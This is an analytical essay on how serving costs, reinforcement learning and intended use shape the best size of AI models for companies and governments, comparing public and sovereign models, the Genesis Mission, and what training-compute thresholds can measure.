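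Anthropic's accounts limit how wrong Nesov can be. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports, from the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including training, in the June quarter. That spending was 48% of revenue, so 52% would have been left even if all of it had gone to serving. For the margin to be 85%, serving would have to account for about 31% of the compute bill, which is plausible for a company that trains as much as Anthropic does.

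Other estimates differ widely. Before the prospectus became public, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the same quarter. That is below 52%, so it is right only if Anthropic has large costs of sale besides compute. After the filing, Palazzolo gave a figure of 85% in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If that is the margin on serving, it supports Nesov.

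In the next quarter, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell to 1.72, according to the investment research firm Sacra, and Anthropic blamed the decline mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, cites press reports of $16.8 billion in revenue for that quarter, so the short-term compute would have been about half of the compute bill. When compute is scarce, a company's average margin over all its chips can be high while the last chips it rents, the ones it needs to serve one more large model, earn much less.

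Compute may not stay scarce. Anthropic has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments would squeeze the company's margins if demand slowed. Slower demand would also make large models cheaper to offer in one respect, because it costs almost nothing extra to run them on chips that Anthropic has already paid for and can't fill with other work.

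The price of Anthropic's fast mode is another sign that its ordinary prices are well above cost. Fable 5.2's fast mode is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the ordinary price, whereas comparable modes cost six times the ordinary price when Pope gave his lecture earlier in the year. In Nesov's example, cutting the batch from 87 long requests to ten delivers each user's tokens 1.8 times as fast but costs five times as much. Unless its hardware has improved a great deal, Anthropic can afford to charge only double because the ordinary price already includes a large margin.

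### Where serving cost still sets the size

The limit is much tighter in the cheap tiers. Anthropic's smallest model cost $1 and $5 at the end of August, and its successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, costs $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's smallest model cost $1 and $6 in June, and its successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs the same as Haiku 5.5. Meta's Muse Ember matches that price for short prompts. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as these models. Between June and November, prices fell by about nine-tenths in the bottom tier, compared with a fifth in the top tier.

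These prices limit how large a model can be. At Nesov's chip price and efficiency, $0.10 covers the cost of reading a million tokens only if the model has fewer than about 165 billion active parameters, or about 33 billion to leave an 80% margin. With his 10-trillion-parameter model, reading the prompt alone would cost nearly eight times the price. At Fable 5.2's $8, the same calculation allows 2.6 trillion active parameters with an 80% margin, twice as many as he guesses Mythos 5 has.

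This difference between tiers helps explain why serving costs led companies to shrink their best models in 2024 but haven't in 2026. OpenAI gave GPT-4o to free users as well as paying ones, so its flagship had to be cheap enough to give away. Companies now use separate models for free services, so the largest model has to be worth its price only to the customers who choose it. Google, for example, runs its free service and the AI features in its search engine on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest Gemini 4 model.

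Those customers do watch the price. Willison reports that Uber limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. He also quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who found that Fable's cost led developers to start choosing which model to use for each task. A large model can also lose its advantage quickly. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, while Fable 5.1, which cost two and a half times as much, scored 53. Fable 5.2 regained the lead on most of Anthropic's own comparisons a few weeks later, but Anthropic still recommends that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. GPT-4.5 had a more severe version of the same problem.

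The size of the largest models is now limited more by the machines available to serve them than by the price per token. *Claude Mythos 3 Capabilities and Additions* argues that flagship models may stay near a presumed 10 trillion parameters until 2028 or 2029, when NVIDIA's next generation of larger racks could serve models of 30 to 70 trillion as efficiently. Google's TPUs could already handle 20 to 30 trillion, but Anthropic also sells through cloud companies that may not have TPUs, which is a reason not to build a flagship that depends on them. The paper allows that a company could build beyond 20 trillion parameters sooner, despite slow and inefficient serving, if the larger model saved enough reasoning tokens in reaching the same answer.

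## Which cost pressures remain for a developer that sells no access

At 100,000 tokens a day each, the 300 analysts from the earlier examples would use about 22 billion tokens in two years. If their government trained the model with 10²⁶ FLOP and divided that budget as the corrected Chinchilla formula recommends, the model would have about 1 trillion parameters and be trained on about 16 trillion tokens, or about 750 for every token the analysts use. Serving costs would give the government almost no reason to make the model smaller.

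By the same formula, a company with 500 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, should build a model about a quarter the size of the government's, which needs nearly five times the training compute to reach the same quality. The government can therefore reach that quality with about a fifth of the company's training compute, or use the same amount and get a better model.

The government may also accept slow and expensive answers. Nesov's 10-trillion-parameter model runs at nine tokens a second on a chain of H100 servers, so a 100,000-token analysis takes about three hours. With only ten long requests on a GB300 rack, the model costs $61 per million tokens, so the analysis costs about $6. A model that cost a hundred times as much to run would produce it for about $600, which is cheap if the answer settles whether another country is breaking a treaty.

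On this argument, a government should build a larger model than a company would, train it on less text for its size, and accept slower output. This is good advice if the model only answers analysts' questions. But a developer may also run its model heavily during training and research, and the argument leaves out the tokens processed then.

### Inference inside training

Companies teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem many times, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The improved model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

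Most methods train a model by comparing its attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, while 512 attempts have a 99% chance. In experiments on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found that the best number of attempts rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Using as many as 2,048 attempts brought no improvement over 512.

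Generating a token takes 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N, at the rates used in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026). If training uses every generated token once, generation takes a quarter of the arithmetic but a much larger share of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation took 49% of the time in each training step for ordinary answers and 58% for long ones. It cites other measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long answers, over 90%.

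If writing takes 70% of the time and a quarter of the arithmetic, the chips do about a seventh as much useful arithmetic per second when writing as when training. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes the low speed mainly to memory bandwidth, which also limits ordinary serving. Chips that finish their attempts early may also sit idle until the longest attempt is done.

A slow model is therefore a bigger problem in training than in use. Training attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which describes a coding model. At nine tokens a second, a model would need about six hours to write 200,000 tokens, so a thousand rounds of reinforcement learning would take more than eight months. At 60 tokens a second, they would take 39 days. Developers can shorten the wait by starting new attempts before the last update is finished, but the model then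 learns partly from attempts by an outdated version of itself. A government therefore has reason to want a fast model even if its analysts can wait until morning for an answer.

Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown fast. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The same paper reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for its o3 model as for o1. *Model Drop* (2026) reports that by May 2026, 85% of the total compute for Cursor's Composer 2.5 had gone to Cursor's own later training. That share includes some continued pretraining, and Cursor started from another company's model, so a government building from scratch should expect a lower figure.

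All this generation raises the cost of training, but it's less clear that it favours smaller models. The serving formula gives one estimate. A generated token takes 8N FLOP in total, as much as four served tokens. If reinforcement learning takes a quarter of all training compute, the developer has as much reason to shrink its model as if it served one token for every pretraining token. The best size is then about 70% of the Chinchilla size, even with no users.

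This estimate assumes that small and large models of equal quality need the same number of attempts to learn a skill. The evidence suggests that larger models need fewer. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), larger models generally did better for the same compute, although a 32-billion-parameter model at first beat a 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) also found that a larger model gets fewer attempts and updates from a fixed amount of compute, but the best way to divide that compute depended on the model, the scoring method and the test.

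The most direct evidence comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on chess puzzles with reinforcement learning. They fitted a formula to the results to estimate the best combination of model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning for each total budget. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million, but the best amount of pretraining text did not differ systematically from the Chinchilla scaling law.

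The study used small models playing a game, and its calculation counts FLOP, which understates the cost of writing. Still, it is the only one of these studies to optimise all three quantities together, and it suggests that the best size is closer to 100% of the Chinchilla size than to 70%. Reinforcement learning gives a government good reason to want efficient hardware and a model that isn't too slow, but much weaker reason to overtrain.

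### One problem can use more tokens than 300 analysts

Using more test-time compute on each problem can be a better investment than further training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* finds that this is often true for problems a model can already solve with enough attempts or reasoning, though further reinforcement learning can also make new problems solvable. A developer that sells no access may use test-time compute especially heavily because it can choose a few problems whose answers are very valuable.

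OpenAI did this in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company describes a group of about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that could run code and send each other messages. They found a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. The model was an internal one that OpenAI was still training, so no customer could use it. (Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* covers the dispute with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster over how OpenAI got there so quickly.)

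The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and about 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. The 300 analysts would need twelve years to read and write a combined 130 billion tokens. Willison (2026) calculates in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that 300 billion output tokens would have cost $15 million at the public prices of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time. At those prices, Navier–Stokes alone would have cost $6.5 million, more than six times the $1 million prize for solving it.

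OpenAI accepted a very high cost for one answer, which supports one part of the case for building differently. But the example contradicts the assumption that a developer without customers will process few tokens. When one problem takes 130 billion tokens, halving the cost per token saves millions of dollars or allows twice as many attempts for the same money.

Using a smaller model to lower that cost makes sense for some problems but not others. Roberts and colleagues found that small, overtrained models are the better choice for easy tasks when the developer plans to make repeated attempts, but extra attempts by a smaller model don't help if only the larger model can find the key idea in a proof. A government that wants answers to a few very hard problems might reasonably choose the larger model and pay for the tokens.

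### Chips that run models can't do research

A government that owns its chips doesn't pay by the token, but while a chip is running a model, it can't be used for other work, much of which is research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

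In Nesov's example, one GB300 rack can run a 10-trillion-parameter model for 87 long requests at once. At that rate, 10,000 agents would need about 115 racks, or 8,300 chips. At 60% of their theoretical speed, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 47 days. A government with only that many chips would have to stop its agents for those 47 days to train another model.

Counting only FLOP misses most of this cost. In 47 days the agents would use only about a fifth as many FLOP as the training run, because the chips spend most of their time reading from memory. A government short of chips therefore has reason to want a smaller KV cache and fewer total parameters, as well as fewer active ones.

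The shortage could be worse where the model has to run at a secure site. Governments seldom publish how many AI chips their classified facilities hold, so suppose one has two GB300 racks. They could run 174 agents. At the pace of the Navier–Stokes agents, these would take seven months to write 130 billion tokens. A site with one server of eight H100s could not hold the model. If half the server's memory went to KV caches, it could run a model of at most 320 billion total parameters at 8 bits each.

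A government site with limited memory can only run a model that fits in it, even if hardly anyone uses the model. The government could still train a large model elsewhere and distil a smaller one for the site. But if it wanted to use the same model everywhere, it would have to build one that was smaller or less sparse than its training budget allowed.

### Three developers with the same training budget

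Suppose that an intelligence agency, a state research programme and a mass-market company can each carry out the same training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for the 1-trillion-parameter model described above. Each wants to match that model's quality with the least total compute over two years of use. The agency has the 300 analysts, the research programme runs 10,000 agents continuously, and the company has 500 million users who each use 10,000 tokens a day.

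The research programme's token use can be estimated from the Navier–Stokes agents, which wrote about 41 tokens a second each, or 13 trillion a year for the whole group. Agents read far more than they write, because each step sends them the growing record of their work. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on construction companies' accounts, about 97% of tokens were input. If nine-tenths of that input comes from the cache, the model has to process four or five tokens for every one it writes. If input makes up 98% of tokens, as in Nesov's figure, it has to process about six. At five tokens processed for each one written, the programme processes 130 trillion tokens in two years.

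The company processes about 150 trillion tokens a month, which isn't extreme by current standards. Google (2025) reported more than 1.3 quadrillion a month, and Value The Markets' *Google's Token Processing* gives 3.2 quadrillion by May 2026, though these totals cover all Google's products and many models.

The table includes three other cases for comparison. It uses the corrected Chinchilla constants and counts only pretraining and serving. Tokens per training token are calculated using the compute-optimal model's 16 trillion training tokens, and the best size is relative to that model's size.

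| Developer and use | Tokens processed in two years | Tokens per training token | Best size | Training tokens at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency, 300 analysts | 22 billion | 0.001 | 100% | 16 trillion |
| Agency, 300 analysts with agents (10 million tokens a day each) | 2.2 trillion | 0.13 | 95% | 17 trillion |
| Government service, 50 million people (1,000 tokens a day each) | 37 trillion | 2.2 | 63% | 28 trillion |
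| Company, 10 million users | 73 trillion | 4.5 | 54% | 36 trillion |
| Research programme, 10,000 agents | 130 trillion | 8 | 47% | 47 trillion |
| Company, 500 million users | 3,650 trillion | 220 | 25% | about 310 trillion |

The agency should build the full-size model and train it at about the Chinchilla ratio. Even if its analysts had agents that used a hundred times as many tokens, the best model would be only 5% smaller. The research programme should build a model about half the full size and train it on nearly three times as much text. Although it has no customers, the programme has more reason to overtrain than the company with ten million users.

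The largest company would want a model a quarter of the size, but it probably couldn't find enough text to train one, since training would take about twenty times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Distillation or a somewhat larger model would be more practical.

These percentages are less certain than the order of the rows. The formula describes dense models, so for sparse models the percentages are best read as a guide to the number of active parameters. Reinforcement learning would make all the models slightly smaller, and the agency's would shrink the most because the agency runs its model for almost nothing else. The research programme's figure also doesn't account for the possibility that its problems need a larger model regardless of cost.

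Sparsity varies less across the three developers than model size does. All three gain from sparse training, and each can sensibly start from the ratios that suit a training cluster, roughly 12 to 1 up to 27 to 1. The agency has no strong reason to depart from these ratios unless its model must fit on a few chips. The company can go somewhat sparser because its batches are large.

The research programme also has many requests, but they are long, so extra experts would take memory from their KV caches and leave room for fewer agents. The programme should therefore keep its number of experts closer to the training optimum than the company does, or even slightly below it.

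### Use matters more than ownership

In the calculation, the best model size depends on how many tokens the model will process after training compared with how many it was trained on, not on who owns it or whether anyone pays for it. If the model will process a tenth as many tokens as it was trained on, the best size is about 4% smaller than the Chinchilla size. If it will process the same number, the best size is a quarter smaller, and if it will process six times as many, the best size is half the Chinchilla size.

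The amount of use that would justify a smaller model also rises with the training budget. A developer with a hundred times the compute should train on about ten times as much text, so it needs ten times as much use to have the same reason to shrink its model. Three hundred analysts would be a significant load for a very small model but a negligible one for a frontier model.

Both companies and governments can therefore build models with or without pressure to keep serving costs low. A company may keep a large model for its own researchers, as OpenAI did with the one that solved Navier–Stokes, or use it only to train smaller ones. Prices and customers then affect that model's design no more than they would a government's. But a government that offers an assistant to 50 million people has much the same reason to economise as a company, even if it charges nothing.

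A government may also change how it uses a model after training it. If it builds the full-size model for its analysts and then decides to run 10,000 agents, it will use about 40% more compute over two years than if it had planned for the agents. If it builds the smaller model for agents and only the analysts use it, it will use about a third more compute than necessary. Neither mistake is disastrous, so a government unsure of its plans might reasonably choose a size in between.

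## What governments and public bodies have built

If the argument so far is right, a government that wants a model for a few hundred analysts should build a large one and, if it is dense, train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. Public bodies have released enough models since 2022 to compare that advice with what they built. The table lists models from public institutions and models that companies built under government programmes or as "sovereign AI", which a country can run and adapt without depending on foreign developers. The last row is a commercial model from Arcee AI, an American company that is now building a model with the US government.

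| Model | Country and year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Training FLOP (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | France, 2022 | 176 billion | 176 billion | 366 billion | 2.1 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon-180B | Abu Dhabi, 2023 | 180 billion | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Fugaku-LLM | Japan, 2024 | 13 billion | 13 billion | 400 billion | 31 | 3.1 × 10²² |
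| Apertus 70B | Switzerland, 2025 | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| A.X K1 | South Korea, 2026 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 303 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Solar Open 2 | South Korea, 2026 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 667 | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| A.X K2 | South Korea, 2026 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 258 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-4 8B | Japan, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 8.6 billion | 12 trillion | 1,400 | 6.2 × 10²³ |
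| LLM-jp-4 32B | Japan, 2026 | 32 billion | 3.8 billion | 12 trillion | 3,200 | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large (commercial) | United States, 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1,300 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |

All of these models were trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus used the most compute, about a sixth as much as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released a year earlier.

### How the ratios compare with the prediction

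Only Falcon-180B clearly fits the prediction. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, trained it on 19 tokens per parameter. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the first publicly documented model of GPT-3's size to follow DeepMind's advice. The developers also took serving costs into account. They trained their smallest model, Falcon-7B, on 214 tokens per parameter. It can run on a consumer laptop, whereas Falcon-180B typically needs a server with eight chips. One would expect this difference in training from a developer that considers how people will use each model, although small models are also cheaper to train for longer.

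BigScience, an international research collaboration, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer. It used only 2.1 tokens per parameter because of timing and data, not because it had no customers. The collaboration had gathered about 341 billion tokens and planned to train on that amount, according to *BLOOM* (2022). DeepMind published the Chinchilla result while training was under way, and BigScience responded by adding 25 billion tokens of repeated text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the same compute would have produced a better model with about 59 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

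Apertus, from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre, departs from the prediction in the opposite direction. Its combination of size and training data minimises total compute only if people run about 65 trillion tokens through it after training, which would take the 300 analysts 6,000 years. Counting only training compute, the best dense model would have had about 250 billion parameters and been trained on a little over 4 trillion tokens. The developers hadn't fixed the ratio of training tokens to parameters in advance, though. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they first planned to train on 9 trillion tokens and then extended the run to 15 trillion, which their training schedule let them do without starting again.

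Twenty tokens per active parameter is too low a benchmark for sparse models. Even when only training costs count, Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives an optimum of about 280 for a model with a sparsity ratio of 25 to 1, and about 150 for one with a ratio of 8 to 1. A.X K2, with a sparsity ratio of 21 to 1, has 258 tokens per active parameter, which training costs alone could explain. Its developer, SK Telecom, nevertheless says in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* that it put inference throughput ahead of strictly compute-optimal training. Sarkar and colleagues' figures are for a budget about 500 times smaller, so the comparison is too rough to show how much training efficiency the company gave up.

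Two other sparse models are heavily overtrained, even by the standard for such models. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 667 tokens per active parameter, with a 17 to 1 ratio of total to active parameters. The larger LLM-jp-4 model was trained on 3,200 tokens per active parameter, with a ratio of about 8 to 1.

Sparsity itself matches the prediction better. The three Korean models have ratios between 16 and 21 to 1, within the range that suits a training cluster. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the predecessor of A.X K2, which was already a sparse model designed with the help of scaling laws. China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has built a sparse scientific model with a trillion total parameters, more than any model in the table (*Intern-S1-Pro*, 2026).

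### Why public models resemble commercial ones

The table's ratios closely follow commercial practice, one to three years later. BLOOM is almost the same as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Falcon-180B has the same ratio as Chinchilla. Apertus 70B has the same number of parameters as Llama 3 70B and about as many training tokens. A.X K2 has 688 billion total and 33 billion active parameters, close to DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion and 37 billion. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports fairly similar figures, 816 billion and 42 billion, for a current commercial model.

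Money explains part of this. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the main Apertus run used about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. At Nesov's price, the run that SK Telecom planned for A.X K2 would cost less than $3 million. By comparison, Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent roughly $500 million on final training runs in 2024. Some public projects are far smaller still. *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024) lists Fugaku-LLM, which researchers trained on a Japanese state supercomputer, at 13 billion parameters and 400 billion tokens.

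A developer that can afford only one large run has good reason to copy a design that already works. BigScience ruled out a sparse model for lack of widely used software to train one on GPUs. Three years later, the Apertus team investigated sparse designs but hadn't reduced the risk enough by the time pretraining began. It also tried training with 8-bit numbers, which made the run about 26% faster, but after about 300 billion tokens the loss rose sharply, and the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and to 16-bit numbers. The schedule was so tight that the team couldn't test learning rates properly at full scale.

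Commercial serving costs also influence public models indirectly, through borrowed methods. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, based their dense model on Meta's Llama 2 and their sparse one on Alibaba's Qwen3 because existing training and serving software already supported those designs. They also used the size of Llama 3's training set as a reference when deciding how much text to collect. Both LLM-jp-4 and Apertus use grouped-query attention, which shrinks the KV cache. A.X K2 takes its attention design from DeepSeek, along with a method that reads only 2,048 earlier positions for each new token. These techniques save money mainly when a model serves many users or processes long texts, but developers with neither need still adopt them as part of the standard design.

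Some of the builders are companies with their own customers. SK Telecom built A.X K2 with a grant from South Korea's science ministry, but it wants Korean industry, and not just government and universities, to use the model. Such a company has little reason to design a model that only a ministry could afford to run.

Outside users probably matter most. Liu and colleagues argue that people should be able to adapt and operate a sovereign model within their own constraints, so they avoided specialised designs. Most of the models in the table are free to download, so others pay for most of the serving. The Decoder reports that a preview of Trinity Large processed 3.37 trillion tokens in two months on OpenRouter. At that rate, it would process about 40 trillion in two years, or 2.4 times its training tokens. That is similar to the earlier example of a government service for 50 million people,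 where the best model was 63% of the Chinchilla size. A government that wants its open model to be useful should count what outside users pay to run it, even though that spending never appears in the government's budget.

The table doesn't test the prediction about a model for 300 analysts, because no developer in it built for so few users. It does show that public ownership alone hasn't led to unusual designs.

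Public developers differ from companies more clearly in how they handle data. Liu and colleagues refuse to use text written by OpenAI's GPT models, Claude or Llama, because the terms of those models conflict, or might conflict, with LLM-jp's release policy. This rules out distillation from some of the strongest teacher models, as well as datasets that other people made with any of the excluded models. Liu and colleagues rebuilt one popular dataset from scratch, using an open-source model to judge which web pages were educational. Applying the resulting filter to 24.5 billion documents took about a day and a half on 128 chips. The Apertus team removed text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, even where older crawls had already collected it. Such rules reduce the supply of text, and a shortage of text favours larger models, although Apertus still had 15 trillion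 tokens.

### Genesis-Science-1

The US government is now sponsoring a model of its own. The Genesis Mission began with an executive order in November 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it as an effort led by the Department of Energy to double scientific productivity within a decade. On 22 July 2026, the department and Arcee announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. On 7 August, the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, a wider programme that will release open-weight science models, starting with Genesis-Science-1 (Department of Energy, 2026).

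According to Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), the company has secured the compute for a "trillion-parameter-class" model, and will train it and build the software around it. Government scientists help choose the problems, supply data and test the results. The model will come with a controlled system for long scientific tasks, such as repairing old code or restarting a failed simulation.

Arcee promised to release the weights and a technical report later in 2026, but it appears to have released neither by early December. The call for contributors suggests that much of the work still remained in the summer. The Department of Energy (2026) gave the first contributors until 28 August to deliver text for pretraining and later stages and until 14 September to deliver material for post-training, and it expected further rounds every three months.

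The announcements give the approximate total size of Genesis-Science-1 but not its active parameters or training tokens. Arcee is basing it on the next generation of its Trinity models, so Trinity Large is the best available guide. That model's ratio of total to active parameters is 31 to 1, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Singh, 2026) gives 17 trillion training tokens. If Arcee keeps the same ratio and the same amount of text, Genesis-Science-1 will have about 32 billion active parameters and take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It would have almost as many active parameters as A.X K2 and need about half as much training compute as Apertus. This is a guess, because Arcee could easily change the ratio or the amount of text for the new generation.

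*Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Arcee built its previous model, Trinity Large, for about $20 million. According to The Decoder, Arcee cut post-training short because it had limited time on its cluster. Arcee is looking for partners who can provide more training capacity for Genesis-Science-1.

Arcee says a national laboratory may need to keep one version of a model for years, retrain it for a narrow field and run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere. These needs limit the model's size even if each laboratory has few users. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit on one server of eight H100s and leave 140 gigabytes for KV caches. At 8 bits, it would need two such servers. Many of the universities and laboratories the programme is meant to help could not run a model several times larger.

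### Governments as customers

A government can also buy access to a commercial model, or accept it as a contribution. In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to a consortium that supports the Genesis Mission. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia offered $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Anthropic and Google also contributed. The pledges are worth more than a hundred times what Arcee spent on Trinity Large.

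Intelligence agencies have reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos. An agency using it can decide how long the model reasons and how many times it attempts a problem, but Anthropic has already set the number of parameters, the amount of training text and the sparsity with its other customers and available hardware in mind. The agency's small number of users therefore has no effect on the model's design.

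But buying may give the agency a much larger model than building would. If Nesov's guess about Mythos 5 is right, the model has about 15 times as many total parameters as A.X K2 and 40 times as many active ones. Even if it was trained on only 20 tokens per active parameter, it would have taken about 30 times as much training compute as Apertus. A government usually has to choose between a very large model designed for a company's customers and a much smaller one designed for its own needs, whereas the theoretical case for building differently compares a company and a government with equal budgets.

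The smaller model still has an advantage because the government can keep it. Arcee argues that a laboratory can't preserve, adapt and run closed American models on its own terms, however good they are. A government that wants both control and frontier quality would have to spend far more on training than any public developer in the table.

### What a national project could train

In 2025, two researchers at Epoch AI estimated how far such spending could go. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, imagine a project that the US government starts, that brings private AI resources together, and that receives the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. Apollo's peak was about 0.8% of GDP, or $244 billion a year today. They assume that the government spends this much each year for three years and then uses all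 the chips for a single training run of 100 days:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of spending that goes on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each dollar buying 30% more computing power than the year before. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second per dollar at 16 bits. The final 2 accounts for training at 8 bits, which doubles the speed. The 0.4 is the assumed fraction of their theoretical maximum that the chips reach. Spending at the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would halve the result.

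The article's second estimate uses Nvidia's sales to project chips equivalent to 27 million H100s. By the article's calculation, these could do about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. At the first estimate's 40% efficiency and 8-bit speed, the total would be closer to 1.8 × 10²⁹. The article's headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and 500 times that of Grok 3, which it treats as the largest training run at the time.

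Berg and Ho are estimating what is physically possible, not predicting that such a project will happen. They assume ample money and political support, and they set aside the effect of such huge orders on chip prices. They warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply, and they note that developers normally need time for smaller test runs before they increase compute a thousandfold. A project that follows the first calculation now looks unlikely to meet the 2027 date, since three years of spending that began today would end in late 2029. Taking over chips that companies already own would be faster. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling the country's chips would increase the largest project's compute four or five times, even without extra spending.

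The Genesis Mission is far smaller than Apollo. The companies' $2.4 billion is about 1% of one year of Apollo-level spending, and even the mission's existing budget is contentious. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told Zhang that reports of his office diverting research funds to it were wrong.

A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would also raise a design problem that today's public models don't have. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the best dense model would have about 39 trillion parameters and train on about 520 trillion tokens, 33 times as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Even with four passes over the same text, the project would need 130 trillion unique tokens. It would probably have to generate text, put much of its compute into reinforcement learning, or build a model with even more than 39 trillion parameters.

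### What outsiders could detect

Public evidence can't rule out classified government models that look nothing like the ones in the table. Outsiders would be more likely to notice a larger project. Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. A government could hardly hide power plants, chip orders and construction on that scale, even if it kept their purpose secret.

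A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much easier to hide, although it would use about 15 times as much compute as Apertus did. At 8-bit precision and 40% efficiency, it would take about 15,000 H100s for 100 days. Using Berg and Ho's figure of 10,200 watts per eight-chip server, plus 10% for cooling and other overheads, the chips would need about 21 megawatts. A single large data centre could supply that, and a government that already runs big computing sites might not need a new building. Outsiders might find hints in budget documents, contracts and recruitment, but a classified programme can conceal most of those.

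Physical evidence would also reveal little about the model's size or how much text it was trained on. Someone who knew the number of chips and how long they ran could estimate the most FLOP that the training run could have used, but not how the developer divided that compute between parameters and text. Purchases of large scale-up systems would suggest that a government wanted to run a very large model quickly, but the same machines are useful for training and for running many agents. Outsiders would need a leak, an inspection or disclosure by the developer to learn the number of parameters and training tokens.

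## What training-compute thresholds measure when models are built differently

Training FLOP appeals to lawmakers partly because outsiders can roughly estimate the compute used in a secret training run from its chips and electricity, even when they can learn nothing else about the model. A developer can also calculate 6ND months before anyone can test the finished model, because it chooses the model's size and amount of training text before the run begins. The calculation gives a single number and doesn't require agreement on a set of tests.

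Training FLOP also used to be a good indicator of a model's abilities. Developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text, and abilities rose fairly predictably with compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) explains that a compute threshold lets regulators single out the few models whose abilities are especially significant or uncertain and leave the great majority alone.

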